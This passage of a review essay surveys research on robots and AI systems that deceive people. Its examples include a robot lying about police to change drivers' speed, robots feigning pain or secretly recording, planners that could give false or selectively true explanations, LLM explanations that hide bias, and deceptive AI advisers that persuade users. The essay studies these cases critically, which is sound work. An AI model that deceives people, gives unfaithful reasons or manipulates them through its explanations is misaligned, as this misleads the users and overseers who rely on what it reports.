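Critics of emotional robots also fear that older people will become attached to them. Anouk van Maris and colleagues introduced 14 older adults to a robot that expressed emotions through its voice and posture. Most felt little attachment and did not become more attached over time, but a few were strongly attached from the start and remained so. The study was too small to show how common such attachment is or who is likely to develop it.

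### Apologies after a lie

Kantwon Rogers and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after people discover that a robot has lied to them. In the experiment, as Esposito and colleagues describe it, a robotic assistant gave people false information about police during a simulated drive to influence how fast they drove. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. The lie worked on 45% of those in person and 31% of those online, often because they assumed that the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

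Esposito and colleagues compare this with an earlier study without a robot, in which they say only 11% of drivers broke the speed limit. For the comparison to support their claim that the lie slowed people down, 11% would have to be the share who kept to the limit.

After the drive, people learned that the robot had lied, and it gave one of five responses: no apology, a basic apology that admitted the lie, a basic apology that did not, an apology with an explanation, or an emotional apology. Trust fell after all five, both in person and online.

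The online participants' trust did depend on the type of apology. Esposito and colleagues write that the apology without an admission left trust lower than the other responses did. However, their summary of the statistics concerns the change in trust, and a smaller change would mean that this apology preserved trust best. That reading fits the other experiments better, because a robot that says only that it is sorry lets people suppose that it made an honest mistake. If so, the apology works by giving people a second false belief, about why the robot misled them.

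The emotional apology raises a similar problem, because the robot makes up for one deception by pretending to feel regret. The method tested in the review's largest study, a 2023 experiment by Andres Rosero with 1,565 people, raises it too. When a robot justified a moral decision by referring to what it wanted, people blamed it less and lost less trust in it, even if they disagreed with the decision. But Esposito and colleagues consider the robot's claim to want something deceptive in itself. None of these results shows that a robot can fully regain people's trust by telling them plainly that it lied.

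### Which deceptions people condemn

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge the three types of deception that Danaher distinguishes. Each person read one of three short stories. In the first, a robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In the second, a housekeeping robot in a rented holiday home secretly records the guests. In the third, a robot helping a shop worker move a heavy object says it is in pain, so she tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

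| Story and type | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave a common justification | Said nobody else had deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind lie (external state) | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% | 79% |
| Hidden recording (hidden state) | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% | 20% |
| Feigned pain (superficial state) | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% | 75% |

People rated the kind lie and the feigned pain as about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned pain. Their approval must therefore have depended on something besides how deceptive the robot was. Most people who justified the lie said that it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. But opinions about the lie varied widely, and many people disapproved of it even though the average rating showed modest approval.

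The ranking seems to support Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst kind, but the study cannot establish this because it used only one story for each type, and the stories also differed in who benefited and who suffered. The lie comforts Maria, the recording serves the owner of the house, and the feigned pain leaves a human to do the lifting. Readers might have approved of a robot that feigned pain to stop a child from kicking it, and condemned one that lied to Maria to sell her something. Rosero and colleagues recommend testing each type with several stories, and using scenarios that need only small changes to represent all three types.

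Another weakness is that not all readers said they had judged the behaviour the researchers intended. When asked, between 60% and 72% explicitly named the lie, the recording or the expression of pain. Some of the others gave vaguer answers, such as "talking".

After the story about the recording, 111 people said that the owner or manager of the house had also been deceptive, while only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, most people said that only the robot had deceived anyone, and many of them also said that it was merely a programmed machine. Many readers do not look for a responsible person unless the story includes an obvious candidate, even if Sætra is right that only people can be responsible for a robot's deception.

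The people responsible for a robot can benefit when others blame the robot instead. Rosero and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which students received harsh feedback while studying. The students blamed an artificial agent they thought was preprogrammed less than an avatar they thought a person was controlling live. The agent appeared on a screen, so the result may not hold for robots.

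### What short encounters leave out

Readers of the recording story knew about the camera from the start, so they were judging a deception of someone else. A guest who discovers the recording after a week in the house might be angrier than they were, or might not mind because she liked having the beds made. Live experiments are closer to that situation, but ethical rules limit what researchers can hide and how much harm the deception can cause. Few experiments have tested concealed abilities. In one that did, with 20 participants, the robot hid only its ability to move faster, and people felt outwitted when it suddenly sped up.

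Most of the live encounters were also short. Kim and colleagues note that over repeated meetings, their robot's teasing might lose its novelty or damage trust more severely. The woman in the invented example will hear thousands of statements from her robot over several years. An experiment with ten rounds cannot show whether she is more likely to learn to discount its compliments, as Dragan's viewers learned to discount an exaggerated movement, or to come to rely on everything it says because most of it is true.

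The participants were adults, often at universities. Esposito and colleagues could not compare cultures because the studies reported ethnicity too inconsistently. They also found that researchers had mostly studied false statements and misleading cues, and had rarely tested what happens when a robot leaves out something important. Another problem is that small studies are less likely to be published if they find no effect.

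Trust is an awkward measure of harm. People who trust a robot less after catching it in a lie may simply have reached a more appropriate level of trust. A lie that nobody discovers leaves trust unchanged or even increases it. The players who never noticed the dishonest referee had no reason to complain, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect any harm to the woman who wrongly believes that her daughter phoned.

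## How can a robot's explanation mislead?

The woman in the invented example could ask her daughter and learn that she never phoned, but she has no similar way to check the robot's explanation of why it took the garden corridor. How such an explanation goes wrong depends partly on how the robot produces it.

### Where explanations come from

A robot that plans its actions can explain them by reading out part of the plan. Its planning software uses a model of the task, which lists facts about the world, the goal, and the requirements and effects of each action. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot called Fetch that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives off, or it may topple over. If someone asks why it tucked in its arm, it can answer from its model that moving requires this. Such an answer is faithful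 to the robot's reasoning, but it can still be false, because the model may be wrong. For example, a robot may avoid a corridor because its map shows a puddle there, and truthfully give that as its reason, even though the floor dried an hour ago.

Some robots explain their actions by reading from a log, a timed record of what they sensed and did. Suppose a robot reports that its wheels slipped at 14:02 and its route changed at 14:03. Most listeners will conclude that the slip caused the change, but the log shows only the order of events. The robot may have changed its route because somebody called it.

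A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so a robot controlled by one can explain an action by repeating the questions and answers that led to it. Neural networks, which control many of the most capable robots, contain no such questions, but engineers can train a tree to imitate the network and read out the tree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a tree to choose the same actions as the agent, follow the tree's questions to the action someone asked about, and have an LLM put those questions into a sentence.

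Each step can introduce an error. The tree may choose the same action as the network for a different reason, just as two drivers may brake at the same junction, one for the red light and the other for a pedestrian. The path through the tree covers only the current action, so it may reveal little about the next one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an LLM rewording a faithful technical explanation may over-interpret it, leave parts out or invent causes.

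The easiest method is to give an LLM the record of events, without using the tree, and ask it why the robot acted as it did. If the record doesn't contain the reason, the LLM has to guess one from what robots in such situations usually do.

### Changing the listener's model

People who ask a robot "why?" usually have their own idea of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues criticise earlier planning systems for explaining a plan only in terms of the system's own model, which they call a soliloquy. They propose "model reconciliation", in which the robot compares its model with the listener's and says whatever will change the listener's model until the robot's plan looks best.

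Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot has chosen the plan that is cheapest in its own model. The plan needs explaining if it looks too expensive in the human's model, M_H:

C(π, M_H) > C\*(M_H)

A complete explanation turns M_H into a new model, M′, in which no plan is cheaper than the robot's:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

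A person who thinks the Fetch robot can drive with its arm out will see tucking the arm as a wasted step. Once she learns that moving requires a tucked arm, the plan makes sense, and the robot doesn't also have to tell her about its torso. To find the shortest complete explanation, the software starts from her model of the robot and tries changes until the plan is optimal. Each change must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot never says anything it has recorded as false.

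This method requires the robot to know what the listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume it does, although they say the robot would have to learn this in practice. They also assume the listener can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. If either assumption fails, an explanation that should be enough may leave the listener with a false belief.

The rule against false statements is separate from the rest of the method, and a programmer can remove it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give an example of what could happen without it. Two rescuers are searching a building after an earthquake. One is taking a roundabout path, and the other, who has only the old map, asks why. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and the first rescuer would have to list them all to explain the path truthfully. Falsely saying that a door on the left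 is blocked would explain it at once.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot can bring medicine to a ward by corridor A or corridor B. The nurse thinks A takes four minutes and B takes six, so she asks why it came by B. Any statement that makes her think A would have taken more than six minutes will satisfy her.

| What the robot says | The facts | How long the nurse now thinks A takes | Assessment |
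|---|---|---|---|
| "A is wet" | Water adds five minutes, so the robot took B | Nine minutes | True, and the real reason |
| "A is locked" | A is wet but open | She thinks nobody can get through | False |
| "A is wet" | Water adds one minute, and the robot's owner wanted photographs taken in B | More than six minutes | True but misleading |

In the last case A would have taken five minutes, so it was still quicker than B. The nurse doesn't know how much delay the water causes, so she assumes it is more than two minutes, because otherwise the robot would have taken A. If the robot had told her that the water adds one minute, B would still have looked like a detour, and she would have kept asking. Under the formal theory, this explanation would fail if it had to include the length of the delay, but in ordinary speech the robot can leave it out. The nurse never hears about the photographs, which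 she might have objected to on behalf of the patients in corridor B.

All three answers make the robot's choice look equally sensible to her, so a designer who tests explanations only by asking whether people accept the plan will not learn whether the explanations are honest.

Even a true explanation that the software picks by the rules can depend on a listener's false belief. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this kind of planning, notes that a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission, because the robot may rely on the listener's other mistakes to keep it short. If the nurse wrongly thinks that a third corridor has closed, the robot can justify B without mentioning that corridor. The book also points out that a true explanation is easier to compute than a lie, because the robot has to search only the differences between two models, while a lie could change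 anything. The lie may still be quicker to say, as in the rescue example.

A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) describes this as a white lie or a lie by omission when the expectation rests on a false belief. If the hospital robot spent nine minutes going through the wet corridor A to avoid puzzling the nurse, she would still think the floor was dry and might slip on it later.

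### Reasons that the robot did not use

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), defines a justification as a good reason for a decision and an explanation as the actual reason. It criticises researchers for choosing explanations that people find intuitive, such as pictures suggesting that a model relies on the same parts of an object as a person would.

The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. The cup may well have been dirty, but that was not why the robot replaced it. In a less troubling example from the survey, a robot solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a diagram. The diagram is a good answer for someone who asked how to solve the problem, but it misleads someone who asked how the robot solved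 it.

Sometimes a robot gives a reason that it did not use but that is close to the real one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online about their rescue scenario, in which the teammate giving or receiving the explanation was either a human or a robot. In one explanation, the rescuer said that two parts of the building did not connect, which was true but had not been used in planning. When both teammates were human, more than half of the participants approved of this explanation and 15% opposed it. Support was stronger when one teammate was a robot. People also leaned towards accepting the lie about the blocked door, but once they heard that the teammate would find out, they still did so only if the teammate was a robot.

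The approval of the true statement seems reasonable, because the rescuer used facts about the rubble and the statement summarises them. By contrast, the woman's robot gave the distance as its reason, which did not summarise the fact that its wheels were slipping.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often an LLM gets an agent's reasons right. They used a simulated rescue mission on a grid, in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. Because they had written the agents' rules, they knew the real reason for every move. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The most revealing moves were those that both kinds of agent would make, but for different reasons.

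When the agent was exploring in these ambiguous cases, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time if given the path through the decision tree. It was never right when given only a record of the agent's observations and actions, or no record of its behaviour. It assumed that an agent on a rescue mission must be trying to clear rubble and reach victims. Even with the path, it named the agent's exact goal only 35% of the time. Each percentage comes from 20 explanations. Newer models may do better, but they still can't find the agent's reason in a record that doesn't include it.

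The LLM also invented details, such as false statements about the situation, but did so much less often when it had the tree. It sometimes invented more with the raw record than with no record, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had no information. More data may therefore make an explanation sound better informed without making it more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then showed explanations to 29 people and asked them to mark any errors. They found no significant link between the errors people marked and the actual errors, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect invented information. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out some ability to spot errors. People also liked explanations based on the raw record about as much as those based on the tree, even though they predicted the agent's next move far less accurately when given the raw-record ones. Some said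 in interviews that they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that an explanation gives the agent's actual reason. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough ideas people have about what their pets are thinking. Their results partly support this, since people's odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none. But people also use explanations to decide whether to object or whom to blame. The nurse could correctly predict that the robot will use corridor B on wet days and still not know that its owner is photographing her patients.

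### When a language model explains its own choice

An LLM that both chooses and describes a robot's actions may still not give the real reasons for them, as an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) suggests. The researchers had GPT-3.5 choose 100 times between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

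Matton and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measure of faithfulness. For each concept in a question, such as age or gender, they estimate two things:

- The concept's effect is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts, on average, when they change that concept and nothing else.
- Its implied effect is how often the model's explanations indicate that the concept influenced the answer.

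Faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between how much each concept affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. Because a correlation ignores scale, a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every influence in the right proportion but far too rarely. The influential concepts that its explanations omit may therefore be more informative than its overall score.

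Researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of bias and of the models' safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. All three models are now old, and none was controlling a robot, so these results don't show how often a current robot would give an unfaithful reason.

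More recently, Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) called LLMs' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but "questionably faithful". One of their arguments is that an LLM produces its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. This is a reason not to take the explanation on trust, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites more direct evidence from recent studies of how reasoning models behave. These models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often leave out factors that they use and may settle on an answer before they have written much of the reasoning.

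People have similar failings. Wang also cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* argues that human failings do not justify accepting the same from machines. That seems right for a robot whose engineers can record what its planner used, since nobody can record a person's thoughts in this way.

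Testing faithfulness is difficult. A common method is to delete the words that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that an LLM may answer the same question differently each time it is run, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Matton and colleagues avoid some of these problems by sampling several answers and having another LLM make natural-sounding edits to the question. But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by an LLM may contain hidden patterns that affect the result. The evidence that unfaithful explanations occur and sound convincing is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how often they occur.

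### Misleading without a false reason

A robot can mislead someone by choosing what to compare its action with. Chakraborti and colleagues cite psychological work showing that explanations typically involve a contrast. The nurse who asks "Why did you take B?" means "Why B and not A?" If the robot replies that it can't climb stairs, it gives a true reason for preferring B to the staircase but doesn't explain why it didn't take A.

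Many AI systems allow an even wider choice of explanations. *Manipulation Risks in XAI* (2023) describes the "disagreement problem", which is that different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and a single method can give several. A company could therefore choose the explanation that suits it best without inventing anything. Its customer would see only that explanation and would not know there were others.

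*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) discusses "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but justify nothing. A robot might tell a nurse, "I took corridor B because my route went that way." She learns nothing about either corridor, but she may think the robot compared them. Designers can use such explanations deliberately to win trust.

Too much information can have a similar effect. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a credit decision whose explanation lists all the available information about the applicant, although most of it made no difference. The hospital robot could recite its battery level, the positions of eleven trolleys and the width of both corridors, and mention the photographs somewhere in the middle. Everything it said would be true, but the nurse would be unlikely to work out which item mattered. Speech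 makes this worse because she can't skim it. Mazzola and colleagues note that explanations from LLMs can be so wordy that they disrupt the interaction, especially in a group.

A social robot's manner can also make a poor explanation more persuasive. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026), in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, discuss "social" explainable AI, which treats explanation as an interaction between a person and a system. They accept that explanations can protect people from deception by AI, but argue that explanations also bring risks. For example, LLMs tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which Herrewijnen and colleagues think makes people more likely to accept the models' explanations.

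Designers also adapt explanations to what each user cares about. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that this can steer people's decisions, especially if the explanation is inaccurate but plausible. For example, the robot might know that the nurse worries about falls and tell her, "I was afraid someone would slip in corridor A." That would signal a fear the robot does not have and make her less likely to ask whether there was another reason. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, investigate the wider danger that research on which explanations satisfy people could help someone produce deceptive ones. Experiments can test whether such explanations change people's decisions, and the next section describes one on route advice.

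A listener can also draw a false conclusion from a true explanation. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not credit-worthy?" An AI model may rely on something that merely tends to accompany the real cause, so a correct explanation of the model's decision may describe the world poorly. For example, if a robot truthfully says that it avoided a corridor because its sensor classified the floor as wet, a listener may conclude that the floor was wet when it was only shiny.

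Zhang and colleagues found that an explanation can be correct but give too little information about what an agent will do next. When an agent following the rubble-clearing strategy was one step from its immediate goal, all the explanations based on the decision tree gave its strategy and goal correctly. But when an LLM used those explanations to predict the agent's next action, it was right only 40% of the time, compared with 75% when it used explanations based on the raw record. The path through the tree explained the step the agent was taking but contained little about what it would do after reaching the goal.

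### Between accident and intent

Several of these failures can happen by accident, but a company can also cause them on purpose. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, calls deception unintentional when it comes from the limits of an explanation method or from human factors, such as cognitive biases. Intentional deception takes the form of fabrication, concealment or manipulation. In the hospital example, "A is locked" would be a fabrication if the owner had programmed the robot to say it, and leaving out the photographs would be concealment.

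Tekkesinoglu thinks that a simple division into accident and intent is not enough, and describes a grey area that depends on degrees of both intent and action. It includes cases in which someone knows the limits of an explanation method and wilfully ignores or exploits them. The care company could do either without anyone writing a false sentence for the robot to say. Suppose its engineers find that the woman's robot often gives distance as its reason when its planner did not use distance. If the company leaves the software alone because customers like the answers, it is ignoring a known fault. It would be exploiting a method's limits if it tried five explanation methods and picked the one that never mentions the carpet on which the robot slips.

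This helps with a question Danaher's definition of deception left open, which is whether wanting a robot to sound plausible counts as an ulterior end. On Tekkesinoglu's account, whether it counts can change over time. The robot's first misleading answer about the corridor may have been an accident, but the same answer is closer to deliberate deception if the company keeps the software after learning that it gives misleading answers. An outsider would find this change hard to establish because the robot's words stay the same. Tekkesinoglu similarly notes that auditors and regulators may struggle to distinguish strategic misuse from a choice of method made in good faith. An auditor would need to know what the company's tests had shown and which other methods it had tried.

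Responsibility is also hard to assign when several things go wrong together. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Do Explanations Fail?* that the harm often comes from a combination of failures, which researchers miss if they study technical faults and users' misunderstandings separately. If only the woman's expectation about future trips were corrected, her robot's software would still produce unfaithful reasons. But a faithful answer might not be enough either, because if the robot had told her only that its wheels slipped on the carpet, she might have taken this for a single mishap and still expected it to come that way if she fell.

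## Do misleading explanations change what people believe and do?

A misleading explanation does little harm if people ignore it. Masters and colleagues tested whether people would ignore misleading explanations from AI route advisers that worked against the driver. In their hypothetical example, a shop owner pays for such an adviser to send more cars past the shop, whether or not that route suits the people in them.

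Fifty people recruited online, with an average age of 41, looked at maps. Each map showed several routes between two points, with a travel time for each but no other information about the roads. Participants first chose a route without help. An adviser then recommended one, typically longer than necessary, and they chose again. None of the advisers had a genuine reason for its recommendation, but four gave something that sounded like a reason. At the end, participants said which adviser, if any, they would install in their own car.

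| Adviser | What it offered as a reason | How often people changed their route | Chose to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long general remarks about directness, topography and the timing of traffic lights | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas relating time to distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |

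The exhaustive adviser was one of the two most persuasive, although nothing in its explanation was false. A fifth adviser, built to try out the researchers' design guidelines, also recommended a wrong route but gave no explanation. It listed the routes in a plain table ranked by speed, and people changed their route only 10.7% of the time.

Altogether, 88% of participants changed a route at least once, but each heard from several advisers and had to change only one route to be counted. Changing a route also doesn't prove a false belief. The travel times were on the map, so participants who switched to a slower road could see that it was slower. They may have falsely believed that the adviser knew something about the traffic lights, or they may not have cared about a few minutes on an imaginary journey. The answers about installation are better evidence of false beliefs, since people mostly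 wanted to keep the two advisers that had misled them most often.

It is also unclear why the plain table was so much less persuasive than the two best talkers. The table left out the explanation and put the travel times side by side, and either change could have made people harder to persuade. With only 50 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain.

### The same advice with and without a reason

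A better test of an explanation gives everyone the same advice but gives only some people a reason for it. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen et al., 2024) did this in an online survey of 162 people. Participants thought they were helping to label data for a system called SAL3. They judged from a few measurements whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 picked its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases so that half of its answers were wrong.

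One group saw only SAL3's answer, while the other also saw a reason. For example, SAL3 rated a 28-year-old woman's risk of stroke as low, and the reason given was that 86% of people with similar values also had a low risk. The figure came from real records, but the software looked for it after picking the answer and did not show how many people it had left out of the comparison. When fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported an answer, the software switched to another kind of explanation that left out the percentage.

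When SAL3 disagreed with participants, the odds that they adopted its answer were about twice as high if it gave an explanation. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could range from almost nothing to more than a fourfold increase. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and said they trusted the system more. Their higher confidence is some evidence that the explanations affected beliefs and not just choices. But no group received a genuine explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether misleading explanations persuade people more than genuine ones.

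*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback with and without explanations. In the study, 589 people rated statements on a screen from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and the analysis covered 11,780 ratings of news headlines. After a first rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", and others saw a label followed by "because" and an explanation written by GPT-3, an early LLM. Both the labels and the explanations were sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

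A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. The label therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it doesn't necessarily show that lies are more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point if an honest explanation supports it, but down by three if a deceptive one attacks it. If people's first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations could change them by more points than honest ones could.

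Faulty logic gave people some protection against deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. "Corridor A is locked, so nobody can get through it" is valid even if the door is actually open. "Corridor A is painted blue, so nobody can get through it" is invalid even if the paint is blue. Deceptive explanations with invalid logic left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones did. Invalid logic made no significant difference when the explanations argued against true headlines. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the missing connection, but they did not ask participants directly whether they had.

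People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better than others at resisting deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when a deceptive explanation supported those headlines.

The experiment may understate what a current system could do, because GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models. But the researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept only the most suitable, so an ordinary conversation with the same model would probably have been less persuasive. The explanations were also about the news, whereas a robot explaining its actions is supposed to describe its own workings.

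### False beliefs about the system itself

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could hide how a system reached its decisions. They used the example of software that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The experts in their study were law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. In a first survey, the students overwhelmingly said the software should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two factors the students preferred.

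They wrote explanations in the form of simple rules that imitated the model's predictions. The usual measure of such an imitation is its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model:

fidelity = 1 − P(E(x) ≠ B(x))

Here B(x) is the model's prediction for defendant x, E(x) is the prediction that the explanation's rules would give, and P is the probability that the two differ. An explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful, because its rules may use entirely different information from the model. For example, if everyone in one district belonged to one race and everyone elsewhere to another, a rule about districts would match a rule about race for every defendant.

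Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9% of those who saw the real rules said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender along with the information the students wanted. But 70% said yes when the explanation left out race and gender, and 88% when it also included the information they wanted. All three explanations agreed with the model at least 97% of the time, so differences in fidelity do not explain the result.

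Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences are very large. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender were present, which is better evidence of a false belief than a changed route on a map. They approved of the model because they thought it ignored race. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but they still made the mistake. Six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, and only one trusted it.

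### Reasons with nothing in them

Psychologists had asked much earlier whether a reason needs any content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people using a university photocopier whether they could go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier. The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as a large one otherwise.

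For small favours, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason, 93% when they heard the empty reason and 94% when they heard the real one. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect: 24% agreed with or without it, compared with 42% for the real reason. The usual conclusion, that people accept any sentence with "because" in it, ignores the result for large favours. The experiment also had only 120 participants, divided among six conditions. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Valerie Folkes found that people's willingness to agree depended on the kind of reason they heard, which suggests that they were paying attention to it.

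Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations from an algorithm. Thirty people used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, a second saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third saw explanations of how the app calculated calories and nutritional values.

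Nine of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. So did all ten who saw real explanations, but only two of the ten who saw none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The empty explanations also had some content, since one included a promise that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The four people who chose salad after reading them said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

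Another 2019 experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found no such benefit. Neither faithful nor random explanations raised the trust that people reported in a classification system, and they lowered trust in the most accurate version. Empty reasons may work best when little is at stake and people have no cause to look closely. A robot that asks someone to step aside in a corridor is making a small request, much like the person who asked to copy five pages.

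### Telling good advice from bad

Persuasion is a problem only if it doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. An explanation that persuaded people just when the system was right would improve their decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) looked separately at cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. In an on-screen task, they asked people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI system's suggestion and let them reconsider. The analysis covered 283 participants with 15 cases each, and the system was right in 11 of the 15.

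When participants were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 48% of the time, which the researchers call warranted trust. They gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one 34% of the time, which is overtrust. The lower rate suggests that people could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent.

Written explanations removed most of this ability to tell when the system was right in people who had no experience with AI. They switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%. The explanations described which information had most influenced a real but imperfect model, and nobody had designed them to deceive, so even an honest account of a bad decision can make it more persuasive.

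The analysis was exploratory. The people who saw written explanations or bar charts took part in a later round, with a different AI system from the one that gave no explanations, so the researchers cannot be sure how much of the difference between formats came from the explanations themselves.

Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The system's suggestion matched their own choice, so they had little reason to read on, and the researchers later admitted that they had hidden the instruction too well. Still, a company could expect most customers to overlook an awkward fact in the middle of an explanation they already agreed with.

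*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people learn from experience that an adviser is unreliable. In the first three, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser in a chat window. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an LLM that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

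In the second experiment, nobody told the students which answers were correct. On the fifth question, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 89% of the time, and the one that had been right persuaded them 90% of the time. These were questions the students had felt least sure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, was harder for the adviser because the last question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

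| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

These figures are for students who talked with the adviser. With feedback after each question, they learned to discount the bad adviser. Without feedback, nearly half gave up a correct answer to follow an adviser that had misled them every time, and the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance. As with the headlines, an argument was more persuasive than a bare verdict. Conversations persuaded 42% of students, while a one-line hint stating an answer persuaded 17% of the students who saw only that.

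The students without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, they rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong more often than they did the helpful one. In the third, in discussions of the first four questions, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But they did not carry this suspicion over to the next question.

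In the first experiment, students could not tell, even with feedback, whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them, and they rated the two about equally likely. The players who thought a robot's false announcements were a malfunction had the same difficulty.

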